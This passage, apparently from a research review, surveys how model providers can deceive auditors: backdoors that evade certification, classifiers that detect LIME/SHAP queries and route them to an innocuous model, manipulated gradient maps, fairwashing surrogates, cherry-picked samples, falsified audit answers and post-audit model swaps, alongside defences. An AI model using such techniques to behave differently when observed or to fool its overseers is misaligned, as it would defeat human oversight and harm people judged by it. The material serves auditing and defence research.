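The guarantee does not extend to language. Two sentences with the same meaning may have no words in common, and Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word. One could add noise to the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, but a paraphrase replaces those numbers instead of shifting them slightly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes by using other kinds of noise. A scheme that deletes or swaps words at random might in principle certify a text against a few changed words. It would not protect against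 prompt injection, because the attacker can insert whole paragraphs of any length.

Backdoors fall outside the certificate partly because their triggers are large. A trigger that turns a five-by-five-pixel square from black to white in a greyscale image has a length of 5, far more than the certificate covers. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues found that one form of smoothing neutralises a backdoor only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger can be. A supplier who knows the noise level can build a larger trigger, or protect the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise.

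Goldwasser and colleagues point out a more basic problem in the 2024 paper. The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same near an input, but not that it is right. A supplier who wants a particular person's tax return to pass can make the model give the wrong answer for every input near that return. The model will then give the same wrong answer for the noisy copies, and smoothing will certify it with a large radius. Their own method avoids this because it runs the model at random points across the whole range of inputs, where the supplier cannot corrupt the answers without making the model less accurate.

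The white-box backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about a network as delivered. Every input to a backdoored network has a trigger close by, so a certifier that never certifies wrongly must refuse to certify the network at that distance. If that certifier is efficient, it must also refuse nearly all honest networks from the same training algorithm, because approving them would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the proof rules out. Smoothing avoids this limit only because it certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not the classifier the supplier delivered.

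## Experiments that make an explanation misleading

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem allows for models whose attributions mislead, and several research groups have deliberately built such models. These counterexamples prove that an attacker can fool an explanation method and show what the attacker needs. They do not show how often explanations mislead in practice, because the experimenters picked models on which the method would fail.

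### A model that recognises the explanation method

LIME and SHAP query the model on altered inputs that often look unlike real data. For tables, LIME can add random noise to every value in a row. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that exploit the difference between altered inputs and real data.

Suppose a lender has to give a regulator black-box access to its model. In their design, the lender deploys three components behind one interface:

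1. A biased classifier makes the decisions that the lender wants.
2. An innocuous classifier uses only a decoy, a feature that has nothing to do with race or gender.
3. A detector predicts whether an incoming row is real or altered. Real rows go to the biased classifier and altered rows to the innocuous one.

LIME and SHAP fit their linear models mostly to outputs for altered rows, so the explanation reasonably describes the innocuous classifier, which is never used on real applicants.

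The detector is easy to build. The lender alters copies of its real rows the way LIME or SHAP would, labels each row as real or altered, and trains a standard classifier to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest of 100 trees.

The experiments tested the attack on three datasets. COMPAS holds the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, each labelled as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities and whether each has an above-median rate of violent crime. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased classifier used only race for the first two datasets (for communities, the white share of the population) and only gender for the third. On COMPAS, it gave one label to every African-American defendant and the other to everyone else. Nobody would sell a model this crude, but the right explanation of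 it is clear, since race alone determines the label.

For COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the decoy was an invented column uncorrelated with race, or a combination of two such columns. For German Credit, it was an existing feature, the share of income going towards the loan. In one COMPAS case, before the attack, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature a coefficient of zero. After the attack, it gave race zero and the decoy 0.42.

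### How often race or gender remained visible

With one decoy, LIME wrongly ranked the decoy first for every held-out case in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, and for 91% of cases in German Credit.

SHAP was harder to fool. One decoy pushed race or gender out of first place in 100% of cases in Communities and Crime, 85% in German Credit and 84% in COMPAS. With two decoys, the figures fell to 71% for Communities and Crime and 67% for COMPAS. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's completeness, the requirement that its scores add up to a given total. When no single feature accounts for that total, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several features, and race can then rank above each decoy.

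The attack on SHAP also reproduced the biased classifier's decisions less reliably than the attack on LIME. The version built against LIME matched them in every held-out case. The version built against SHAP matched them in only 91% of cases in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime, because the detector misclassified some real rows as altered ones.

An auditor would normally read further than the first feature. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, rebuilt the attack and reported how often each feature came first, second and third. Adding up those figures gives the share of cases in which race or gender stayed among the top three:

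| Dataset | Decoys | LIME, first | LIME, top three | SHAP, first | SHAP, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 0.0% | 41.9% | 1.9% | 76.8% |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.3% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 71.2% |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 54.0% |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| German Credit | 1 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |

Slack and colleagues write in their introduction that the explanations did not flag race or gender as important for any test case. This claim is too strong for SHAP. On COMPAS with one decoy, race was still in the top three in about three-quarters of cases, usually in second place. The 41.9% for LIME is weaker evidence against the claim, because Slack and colleagues found that race came second or third only about as often as any other feature. The individual percentages are also rough. Race kept first place under SHAP in 16%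 of cases in the original COMPAS experiment with one decoy, compared with 1.9% in the rebuilt version.

The attacker has to know roughly which explanation method the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The auditor's exact settings mattered much less. When Slack and colleagues varied how LIME weights nearby rows and how many reference records SHAP uses, the attack worked just as well.

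The results also depend on the detector's accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines missed rows and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. LIME worked until the detector scored about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP started to weaken at about 0.45 but declined gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment, mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results.

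The attack leaves decisions about real people largely unchanged, so an ordinary fairness audit would expose it. An auditor who ran real COMPAS records through the version built against LIME would find that the labels split perfectly by race, a demographic parity gap of 1. The attack only works on an auditor who looks at explanations instead of decisions. The direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest would also help, because a record with only the race changed is often still plausible, which makes it hard for the detector to tell from a real one. A lender that expected this test could still train a detector for it.

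### Comparing answers on real and altered rows

A model that switches between two classifiers should give itself away, because altered rows will get answers that don't fit those of similar real rows. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, turned this idea into a test. The auditor collects realistic rows, records the model's answer to each, and then scores any new row by comparing its answer with the answers its nearest neighbours received:

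score = d_other / (d_same + d_other)

Here d_same is a typical distance from the new row to the neighbours with the same answer, and d_other is the distance to those with a different answer. If d_same is 1 and d_other is 3, the score is 0.75 and the answer looks normal. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.25 and the answer looks suspicious.

The auditor calculates these scores for real rows and for the altered rows that LIME or SHAP generates, then measures the gap between the two distributions. A gap near zero means the model treats both kinds of row alike. A large positive gap means the model gave many altered rows answers that differ from those it gave their neighbours.

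Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on the same three datasets, with three unattacked models and five attacked ones for each explanation method. For SHAP, the gap was between −0.05 and 0.00 without an attack and between 0.12 and 0.25 with one, so the two were easy to tell apart. For LIME, it was between 0.07 and 0.11 even without an attack, because LIME's altered rows are so unrealistic that an unattacked model's outputs for many of them are odd. With an attack, it was between 0.12 and 0.30. Carmichael and Scheirer report detecting every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME this requires a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12. They found that range by looking at the results, and an auditor with a single unknown model would have to guess it.

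An auditor can also use these scores to repair an explanation. The auditor discards altered rows with suspicious scores, generates new ones until there are enough, and runs LIME or SHAP on the rows that remain. On COMPAS, race reappeared as an important feature with both methods. Carmichael and Scheirer also measured how well the explanation's ranking of features matched the features the model used. For LIME on COMPAS with two decoys, this measure was 0.31 without an attack, 0.10 under attack, and 0.31 after the repair.

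To run this test, the auditor needs realistic data that the company didn't supply. Collecting it can be expensive, although on COMPAS the scoring worked almost as well with a tenth of the data. The test also takes many queries, and Carmichael and Scheirer warn that these might alert the company. They did not study a company that uses the attack only some of the time.

Other researchers have tried to make the altered rows more realistic, and so harder to detect. Carmichael and Scheirer describe a variant of SHAP that draws on nearby records and a variant of LIME that follows expert-written constraints. Both weakened the attack, but the LIME variant works only on discrete data and needs someone to write the constraints.

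All of these defences look for, or try to prevent, a difference between real and altered rows, so they can't rule out other kinds of manipulation. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026), a preprint from August, reports models with a hidden trigger that neither feature attribution nor Carmichael and Scheirer's anomaly detector detects.

### Two methods that change the explanation itself

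Because LIME and SHAP fail at different levels of detector accuracy, Chauhan and colleagues combined them by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They tested the combined score only on COMPAS. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, and then declined gradually. LIME alone starts to fail at about the same point, so the combined score improves on LIME mainly by declining less abruptly.

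One weakness of multiplying the scores is that an attack that drives the LIME score for race to zero also makes the product zero, whatever the SHAP score. Chauhan and colleagues used detectors trained against LIME or SHAP separately, and they acknowledge that they built none against the combination. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the product would perform against an attacker who knows which method the auditor uses. They also do not establish how well the product explains models that nobody has tampered with.

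Rule of Thumb, a method by Rawal and colleagues, avoids the problem in a more basic way by sending no new queries to the model and using only answers the model has already given to real cases. It measures how much knowing a feature would help someone predict the model's answer. If a lender approves 60% of all applicants but only 20% of women, learning that an applicant is a woman greatly lowers her estimated chance of approval, so gender gets a high score.

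To calculate the scores for all features together, Rule of Thumb fits one simple model to the whole set of recorded answers:

predicted answer = F( G + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the known features j )

G is the best guess when no features are known, and fⱼ(xⱼ), the score for feature j, is the adjustment for learning that the feature has the value xⱼ. For yes/no decisions, F turns the total into a probability. The fitting procedure hides features at random, so the adjustments have to give a sensible guess from any subset of the features.

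Against the attack of Slack and colleagues, Rule of Thumb ranked race or gender first in at least 89.5% of cases in each of ten experiments, and in every case in six of them. LIME and SHAP did so in 5% of cases or fewer in all but one experiment. The test was easy for Rule of Thumb because the attack works only through altered rows, which the method never uses, and because the biased classifier depended on a single feature, which suits a model that adds up separate adjustments. Suppose instead that a lender approves applicants who have exactly one of two unrelated characteristics, each of which half of all applicants have. Knowing one characteristic leaves the chance of approval at 50%, so neither gets a meaningful score, even though the two together fully determine the decision.

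Rule of Thumb also measures something different from faithfulness. If a lender's model ignores gender but relies on a job title that mostly women hold, gender may still get a high score because it helps to predict the decision. That score may help an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, but it doesn't show that the model uses gender. The method depends on a truthful record of past decisions, so a company that wanted to mislead an auditor would try to falsify those records or choose which ones to supply.

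### Gradient maps that change while the prediction does not

The switching attack doesn't work on gradient maps because they don't use the altered rows it detects. But a tiny change to the input can change the map. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the maps almost at will by altering images in ways that people could not see, while the network's output stayed nearly the same.

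This is possible because the output and its gradient are different quantities, and keeping one fixed does not fix the other. Take a model with two inputs whose output is whichever input is larger. A network of ReLU units can compute this exactly. Now change each input by 0.01:

| Inputs | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 and 1.00 | 1.01 | 1 and 0 |
| 1.00 and 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 and 1 |

The output is the same in both rows, but all the importance has moved from the first input to the second. This happens because the function's slope changes abruptly where the two inputs are equal. A ReLU network has many such abrupt changes. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. If that surface bends sharply, an attacker can move a short way along it and change the gradient's direction without changing the output. An image has thousands of pixels, so the attacker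 has many directions to choose from.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proposed smoothing the network by replacing each ReLU unit with a rounded version of it. In the example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ becomes

(1/β) × ln(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂)),

where a smaller β means more rounding. With β = 10, the gradient is 0.525 and 0.475 before the change and 0.475 and 0.525 after it. The same attack now moves only 5% of the importance instead of all of it.

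However, smoothing also changes the model slightly, so its output in the example is about 1.07 instead of 1.01. An auditor with white-box access can leave the deployed network unchanged and use a smoothed copy only to draw the map, but the map then describes the copy. More smoothing makes the map more stable but makes the copy differ more from the deployed network.

Smoothing also limits only attacks that alter the input. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned a network's weights to produce misleading maps without lowering its accuracy, and smoothing doesn't undo that training. Schneider and colleagues (2022), whose work Carmichael and Scheirer summarise, tried to detect manipulated maps from Grad-CAM, a related method for image networks, by comparing them with maps from an ensemble of 35 networks. They concluded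 that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject matter, particularly when only a few of the explanations are false.

### Simple models offered as explanations

A company can also explain its model by publishing a simpler one, such as a short list of if-then rules that gives mostly the same answers. The simpler model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is the share of cases where it agrees with the real model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company with an unfair model can search for a surrogate that has high fidelity but looks fair.

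A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a lender approves 450 of 900 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The approval rates are 50% and 30%, a gap of 0.2. A surrogate could match the lender's decisions for everyone in the larger group but approve 20 more people in the smaller one. It would then approve 50% of each group, so its gap would be zero. It would disagree with the real model on only 20 of 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity would be 98%. A real surrogate will usually do worse, because the lender has to find simple rules that pick out roughly those 20 people. However, the smaller the disadvantaged group, the less fidelity the lender has to give up.

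*Washing the Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed checking a surrogate's fidelity separately for each group. In the example, fidelity is 100% for the larger group and 80% for the smaller one, and every error makes the lender look more generous to the smaller group. An honest surrogate's errors are less likely to follow this pattern. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that errors differed between groups significantly more in deliberately fairwashed surrogates than in honest ones.

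To run this check, the auditor needs the real model's decisions on real cases, along with each person's group. With that information, the auditor can ignore the surrogate and calculate the gap of 0.2 directly, which is simpler. Surrogates are therefore most dangerous when people can't see the decisions, or see them but judge the model by its explanation. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post hoc explanations.

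Honest auditors use surrogates too. When they can't query a model, they often train a surrogate to imitate its recorded outputs, then explain the surrogate. The Markup, a news organisation, did this with Amazon's product rankings. Rawal and colleagues repeated the exercise with several surrogates whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 72%, and got different explanations. Of two random forests that were each 69% accurate, one gave 85% of the total importance to whether Amazon owned the brand, while the other gave 26% to that feature and 23% to a column of random noise.

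Brand ownership still ranked first in every imitation, so The Markup's main finding held. Lower down the list, the order depended on which imitation the auditor had trained. A company under investigation could dispute those lower rankings by producing an equally accurate imitation with a more favorable explanation.

### How much control the attacker needs

Only some of these attacks need a dishonest provider with full control of the model. Heo and colleagues retrained the network, and the attacker in Kumar and Kasyap's experiments controls the whole training process. The other attacks need much less control, so this requirement isn't a reason to dismiss them all.

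The switching attack does not require access to the biased classifier's internals. The attacker needs query access, a sample of realistic data, and a position between the model and its users, all of which a firm reselling another company's model would have. *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) reports, from a small test on two datasets, that a broker who can alter only a model's outputs can reduce SHAP's score for a protected feature to effectively zero. An attacker can alter a gradient map by changing only the input, but finding the right change normally requires access to the network's gradients. To present a misleading surrogate, an attacker needs only the model's answers and the authority to publish an explanation.

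The objection is right that someone has to intend the deception and predict how the auditor will look for it, so the auditor can take some simple precautions. An auditor using SHAP may catch a company that has prepared for LIME, so it helps not to announce the method in advance. Mixing the test queries with real records makes an audit harder to detect. White-box access would work even better against the switching attack, because anyone who could read the deployed system would find a second classifier and a detector that chooses between them.

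A suspicious result from Carmichael and Scheirer's test is a good reason to demand the code, but it doesn't establish that the company was hiding discrimination. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that a company may conceal how its model behaves to protect privacy, or to stop competitors from copying the model through repeated queries.

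## Proofs and simulations of fairness audits when the audited company cheats

An auditor who distrusts explanations can compare a model's decisions across groups instead. That comparison would expose the models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP, but only if the auditor sees real decisions about a representative sample of people. A company can interfere by choosing which records the auditor sees, falsifying the model's answers during the audit, or answering honestly and changing the model afterwards.

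Researchers have worked out how much unfairness a company can hide by each method. Their proofs give worst cases or minimum costs under stated assumptions, and their simulations show how close a company could get to the worst case with ordinary data and models.

### Choosing the records

Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in one group and 30% in another, a disparate impact ratio of 0.6. An auditor asks for 1,000 records, and the lender picks them so that the ratio reaches the common threshold of 0.8:

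| | Typical random sample | Chosen sample |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the favoured group | 250 of 500 | 225 of 500 |
| Approved in the other group | 150 of 500 | 180 of 500 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Every record in the chosen sample is genuine, and the two groups are still the same size. The only difference is that the lender has included 30 more approved applicants from the disadvantaged group and 25 fewer from the favoured one.

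Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how far a company can manipulate the sample it gives an auditor before a supervisory authority notices. In their set-up, the auditor sees only the sample, but the authority can demand the full dataset and test whether the sample represents it. They assume the company knows which tests the authority will use.

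They simulated several ways of building the sample. One gives each record a weight and draws records in proportion to the weights. The lender chooses the approval rates it wants to show, and a formula then gives the weights that achieve them while distorting the data least. Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how common each kind of record is in the sample and in the full data. In the example, an approved applicant from the disadvantaged group becomes 1.2 times as likely to enter the sample, and an approved applicant from the favoured group 0.9 times as likely.

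Another method, matching, replaces one record at a time with a copy of another real record. At each step it makes the swap that most improves the ratio per unit of difference between the two records. The remaining methods produce false records. Some adjust an applicant's details until the model changes its decision, and one rewrites the applicant's group or the decision.

Most of the authority's tests work by comparison with honest samples. The authority draws many random samples of the same size from the full data and measures how far each one is from the full data. If the company's sample is further away than 95% of the random ones, the authority rejects it. Lafargue and colleagues used seven tests based on four measures:

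- The KL divergence.
- The Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the records in one dataset to turn it into the other.
- The maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar records are within each dataset and between the two.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which they applied only to the decisions.

They ran each of the first three twice, on complete records and on just the group and the decision.

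The KL tests were best at catching false records, because the divergence is infinite if the sample contains a record that does not exist in the full data. On three of the seven datasets, these tests rejected every sample that contained false records. Weighting and matching use only real records, so they avoid an infinite divergence, and they were the hardest methods to detect.

The next table shows the highest ratio Lafargue and colleagues reached by any method with a sample that passed all seven tests. They trained a neural network on each dataset and treated 5,000 records (Adult) or 20,000 records (the others) as the company's full data.

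| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (US census) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

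The company could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on three datasets. Two of them, income and travel time, started fairly close to that threshold. The third, bank fraud, started at 0.35, but its model flags only about 1% of cases. A sample of 2,000 therefore contains about 20 flagged cases, and swapping a few of them changes the ratio greatly. On the other four datasets, the company stayed well below 0.8. The search covered only 100 random samples per setting, so a company that tried more might do somewhat better.

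Lafargue and colleagues call sample size the most effective way to limit this kind of cheating. In a random sample of 200 of the lender's applicants, chance alone lifts the ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 or more about once in 20 draws. In a random sample of 1,000, this happens less than once in 5,000 draws. The lender needs the same distortion in both cases, but it is easier to detect in the larger sample because the ratio varies much less by chance. If the lender has to submit only 200 records, it can simply draw random samples until one reaches 0.8, which takes about 20 attempts on average.

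Sample size had the same effect with photographs. For image classifiers with a ratio of about 0.35, most 10% samples could reach at least 0.95 undetected, while 20% samples stayed below 0.7. Auditors should still think in numbers of people rather than percentages, since 10% of a small dataset may be very few people.

The tests can wrongly flag honest companies. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of random samples, seven of them could together reject up to 35%, so an authority should not treat a single rejection as proof of fraud. An authority that holds the full dataset, including the decisions, can calculate the ratio of 0.6 directly, without the tests. The tests then mainly help to establish that the company misled the auditor, which is a separate offence in this set-up. Letting the auditor draw the sample is simpler, and Lafargue and colleagues recommend this too.

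### Falsifying answers during the audit

Even if the auditor picks the cases and sends them to the model through the company's interface, the company can change some of the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimum number of answers the company has to change.

Changing one answer alters the approval rate of one group by 1 divided by the number of audited people in that group. The effect is largest in the smaller group, so no single change can reduce the demographic parity gap by more than 1/n_min, where n_min is the smaller group's size in the audit set. To bring a gap of d down to a tolerance of ε, the company must therefore falsify at least

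(d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. In a balanced audit set of 400, n_min is 200, so hiding a disparity of 0.01 takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 false answers. Hiding 0.1 takes 20. If only 40 of the 400 people belong to the smaller group, hiding 0.1 can take as few as 4, which is a good reason for auditors to balance the groups.

Falsifying two answers matters only for a company very near the tolerance. With 200 people from each group, random variation makes the measured gap uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so the audit could not reliably detect a disparity of 0.01 even if every answer were true. It is a more serious problem that a company can hide a disparity of 0.1 by falsifying 20 answers.

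The auditor can set a trap by mixing in check cases, for which it already knows how the model normally answers. For example, it might have submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company falsifies the answer to one of these, the auditor notices. Suppose the company falsifies m of n answers, the auditor has k check cases, and each has a probability q of looking like any other case to the company. The chance of catching the company is then

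1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

With 400 audited people, 20 check cases and q = 1, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a company that falsifies 2 answers and a 64% chance of catching one that falsifies 20. If the company recognises half of the check cases and answers them truthfully, the 64% chance falls to 40%. For a 50% chance of catching the company that falsifies 2 answers, the auditor would need well over 100 check cases.

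Where the check cases come from also matters. Godinot and colleagues suggest either querying the company's public interface or paying people to label the cases. Human labels give the right answer, which may differ from the model's usual answer. Their model trained on COMPAS, the dataset of Florida defendants, was right only about two-thirds of the time, so an honest company using it would contradict about 7 of 20 correctly labelled check cases. The formula therefore applies only if the auditor knows the model's usual answers, and an auditor who can easily get those for 20 people could get them for the whole audit set instead.

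### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every query truthfully and deploy a different model the next day. Its only constraint is that the new model must give the same answers as the old one for everyone in the audit set, because the auditor may ask the same questions again.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, defined what it would take for an audit to survive this. They assume that the auditor knows which class of models the company uses, such as linear classifiers, but not which model in that class. An audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if every model in the class that agrees with the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. In symbols, with S the audit set, h* the audited model, μ(h) the gap of model h and μ̂ the estimate,

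|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every h in the class with h(x) = h*(x) for all x in S.

An accurate estimate of the present gap does not guarantee this. In an example from Yan and Zhang, all models in the class give the same answers for one group but can give any answers for the other. Checking a random half of that other group gives the auditor a good estimate of the gap, but the company can then change its answers for the unchecked half and move the gap by up to 0.5.

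An auditor who knows the class of models can need far fewer queries. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income threshold, and ranks 1,000 applicants by income. The auditor asks about the applicant in the middle, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on, finding the threshold within ten queries. Any threshold model that gives the same answers must match the lender's model on all 1,000 applicants. Yan and Zhang extend this idea to other classes by choosing each query to minimise the number of further queries needed in the worst case. Finding the best query is generally too slow to be practical, so they also provide an approximate method.

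The advantage disappears if the model is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no strategy beats random sampling when the company's model can produce any pattern of answers whatsoever. In that case the answer for one applicant reveals nothing about any other applicant. It doesn't matter whom the auditor checks, only how many people in each group. The gap can still take values across a range of width

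2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked).

With no checks, the gap between group A's approval rate and group B's can be anywhere from −1, where the model approves all of group B and none of group A, to +1, where it does the reverse. Checking 15% of each group only reduces the width of this range from 2 to 1.7.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can widen an existing gap. If N is the number of people whose decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, B the number of people the auditor can check, and s_max the size of the larger group, then the company can always increase the gap by at least

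(N − B) / s_max,

as long as N is larger than B. Take 1,000 applicants in two groups of 500, with approval rates of 50% and 40%. The company can widen the gap by approving the 250 applicants it declined in the favoured group and declining the 200 it approved in the other group, so N = 450. If the auditor checks 150 of these people, the company can still reverse its decision for 300. Each reversal adds 1/500 to the gap, for a total of 0.6. The gap can therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.7. To keep it below 0.2, the auditor would have to check more than 400 of the 1,000 applicants.

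This calculation favors the auditor because it assumes that every check falls on a case the company would like to change. The auditor could choose those cases only by knowing the model's answers in advance. If the auditor instead checks 75 random people in each group, the company can raise the gap to about 0.87. Verma and colleagues prove a related bound for an auditor whose sample must also give a good estimate of the present gap. This requirement gives the company more room to raise the gap, because the auditor has to check some people whose decisions the company would not have changed.

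They describe the simpler bound as exact for groups of equal size. This is true only if the company keeps favouring the same group. In the example, everyone the auditor checked was either a declined member of the favoured group or an approved member of the other. The company could therefore decline all of the favoured group and approve all of the other without contradicting any recorded answer, producing a gap of 1 in the opposite direction. With 150 checks, an auditor that wants to guard equally against both directions can at best limit the gap to 0.85 either way. Random sampling does almost as well, as expected from the 2024 theorem.

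### Whether companies have this much freedom

Ordinary models cannot produce every possible pattern of answers. Godinot and colleagues (2024) tested 500 configurations of four common types of model on three datasets, including COMPAS and Adult. They checked a random 10% of each dataset, then estimated how much the gap could vary among models that gave the same answers on that sample. The range was wider for more flexible models, and on two of the datasets it came close to the maximum of 2 for the most flexible ones.

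However, the configurations that predicted new data best were usually not the most flexible. On COMPAS and Adult, they left the company almost no room to change the gap. This helps an auditor if the company simply wants an accurate model, but a company that plans to cheat can choose a different configuration. In most of the experiments, switching from the most accurate configuration to the one that was hardest to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset, which had 395 students.

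Verma and colleagues also tested ordinary models by searching for the most unfair logistic regression or small neural network that agreed with an audit. The gaps they found were well below those their theorem allows for a company with no restriction on its model. For logistic regression on COMPAS, about 50 checks left the company very little room to cheat. Audit sets made up largely of borderline cases limited the company more than random ones did. The theorem about random sampling doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover such restricted models.

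All these experiments assume that the company deploys a single model of the declared type. But it could keep a list of the audited applicants and their recorded answers, repeat those answers for anyone on the list, and send everyone else to an unfair model. This system can match the recorded answers from any audit, however simple the unfair model is. An auditor with only black-box access could not distinguish it from the declared model, but one who could read the deployed code would find the list. Assuming unlimited flexibility is therefore reasonable for a hostile company whose code nobody inspects, but too pessimistic for one that only retrains its model.

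The bounds also assume that the company knows whom the auditor checked, which it normally does because it answered the queries. Cheating is much riskier without that knowledge. If the auditor secretly holds the answers for 150 random people out of 1,000, a company that changes its decision for just 20 of the 1,000 has only about a 4% chance of avoiding all 150. The auditor can detect the changes only by asking the deployed model the same questions again.

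The example with 1,000 applicants makes the audit look more powerful than it would normally be. If a lender has a million customers, 150 recorded answers protect only the 150 people they cover, and an unrestricted company could widen the gap almost to 1. The auditor needs some way to learn about people outside the original audit set.

### Reference data that the company has not seen

An auditor can defend against cheating by collecting cases with known right answers and keeping them secret. Godinot and colleagues (2026) cite a proof by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues that an auditor can use such knowledge to detect manipulation, provided the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows. For example, if a lender claims that its model predicts repayment with 90% accuracy, but the model's answers during the audit are right far less often, the auditor has grounds to suspect that the company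 altered some of them to equalise results between groups.

This defence fails if the company knows the reference data, because the company can then choose false answers that fit the data. Public benchmark datasets are therefore unsuitable. The auditor has to pay for new data, which becomes less valuable with use because the company sees each case the auditor submits. Reference data also can't prevent a company from changing its model later, unless the auditor keeps some of the data for a second audit.

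### Hiding which answers count

The company can falsify answers cheaply because it knows which ones the auditor will use. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose in the 2026 paper takes this knowledge away:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases, such as 2,000 applicants.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest commits the company to its answers without revealing them.
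3. The auditor secretly picks an audit set, such as 400 of the candidates, and retrieves the answers for those 400 only.
4. The auditor calculates the gap as usual.

The third step uses private information retrieval, which lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one. In outline, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the entry it wants and a 0 in every other position. The company multiplies each answer by the matching number on the list and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. Every other answer is multiplied by zero, so the total is the answer the auditor wants, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The digest lets the auditor verify that the company has not changed its answers in the meantime.

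Godinot and colleagues measured lookup times of about a millisecond for a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, and 3.6 seconds for an 8 GiB database. These times exclude the preparation and running the model on all the candidates. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 people, which should make the protocol easier for companies to accept.

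In simulations on three datasets, the protocol roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheating company without a larger audit set, but results varied greatly with the data. With 50 check cases, the chance rose from 68% to 90% for the racial gap on COMPAS. On a hate speech dataset in which the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The doubling is weaker evidence about the protocol than it appears. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many false answers would be enough for the company to pass with high probability, but they do not prove that it needs that many. In the simulated ordinary audit, the company hides half of its gap. In the simulated hidden audit, it tries to add a safety margin against an unlucky draw, but the margin is so large that it ends up removing the entire gap. The published counts fit this explanation in all seven comparisons. Removing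 twice as much of the gap means falsifying about twice the share of answers, so the check cases catch the company about twice as often.

A bolder company could skip the safety margin. To hide a disparity of 0.1 in a balanced set of 2,000 candidates, it must falsify 100 answers. That is 5% of them, the same share as 20 out of 400, so the check cases are no more likely to catch it than before. But the gap among all the candidates would then be exactly at the tolerance, and the gap in the auditor's random selection would exceed the tolerance about half the time. The protocol mainly adds this risk of failing the audit, because the company can no longer see the audit set and adjust its answers to fit.

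Honest companies can also fail an audit by chance. With 400 people drawn at random from 2,000, approval rates near 50% and a tolerance of 0.05, a perfectly fair model would fail about a quarter of the time. An auditor would need a larger audit set or a looser tolerance to avoid punishing such a company, and both have drawbacks.

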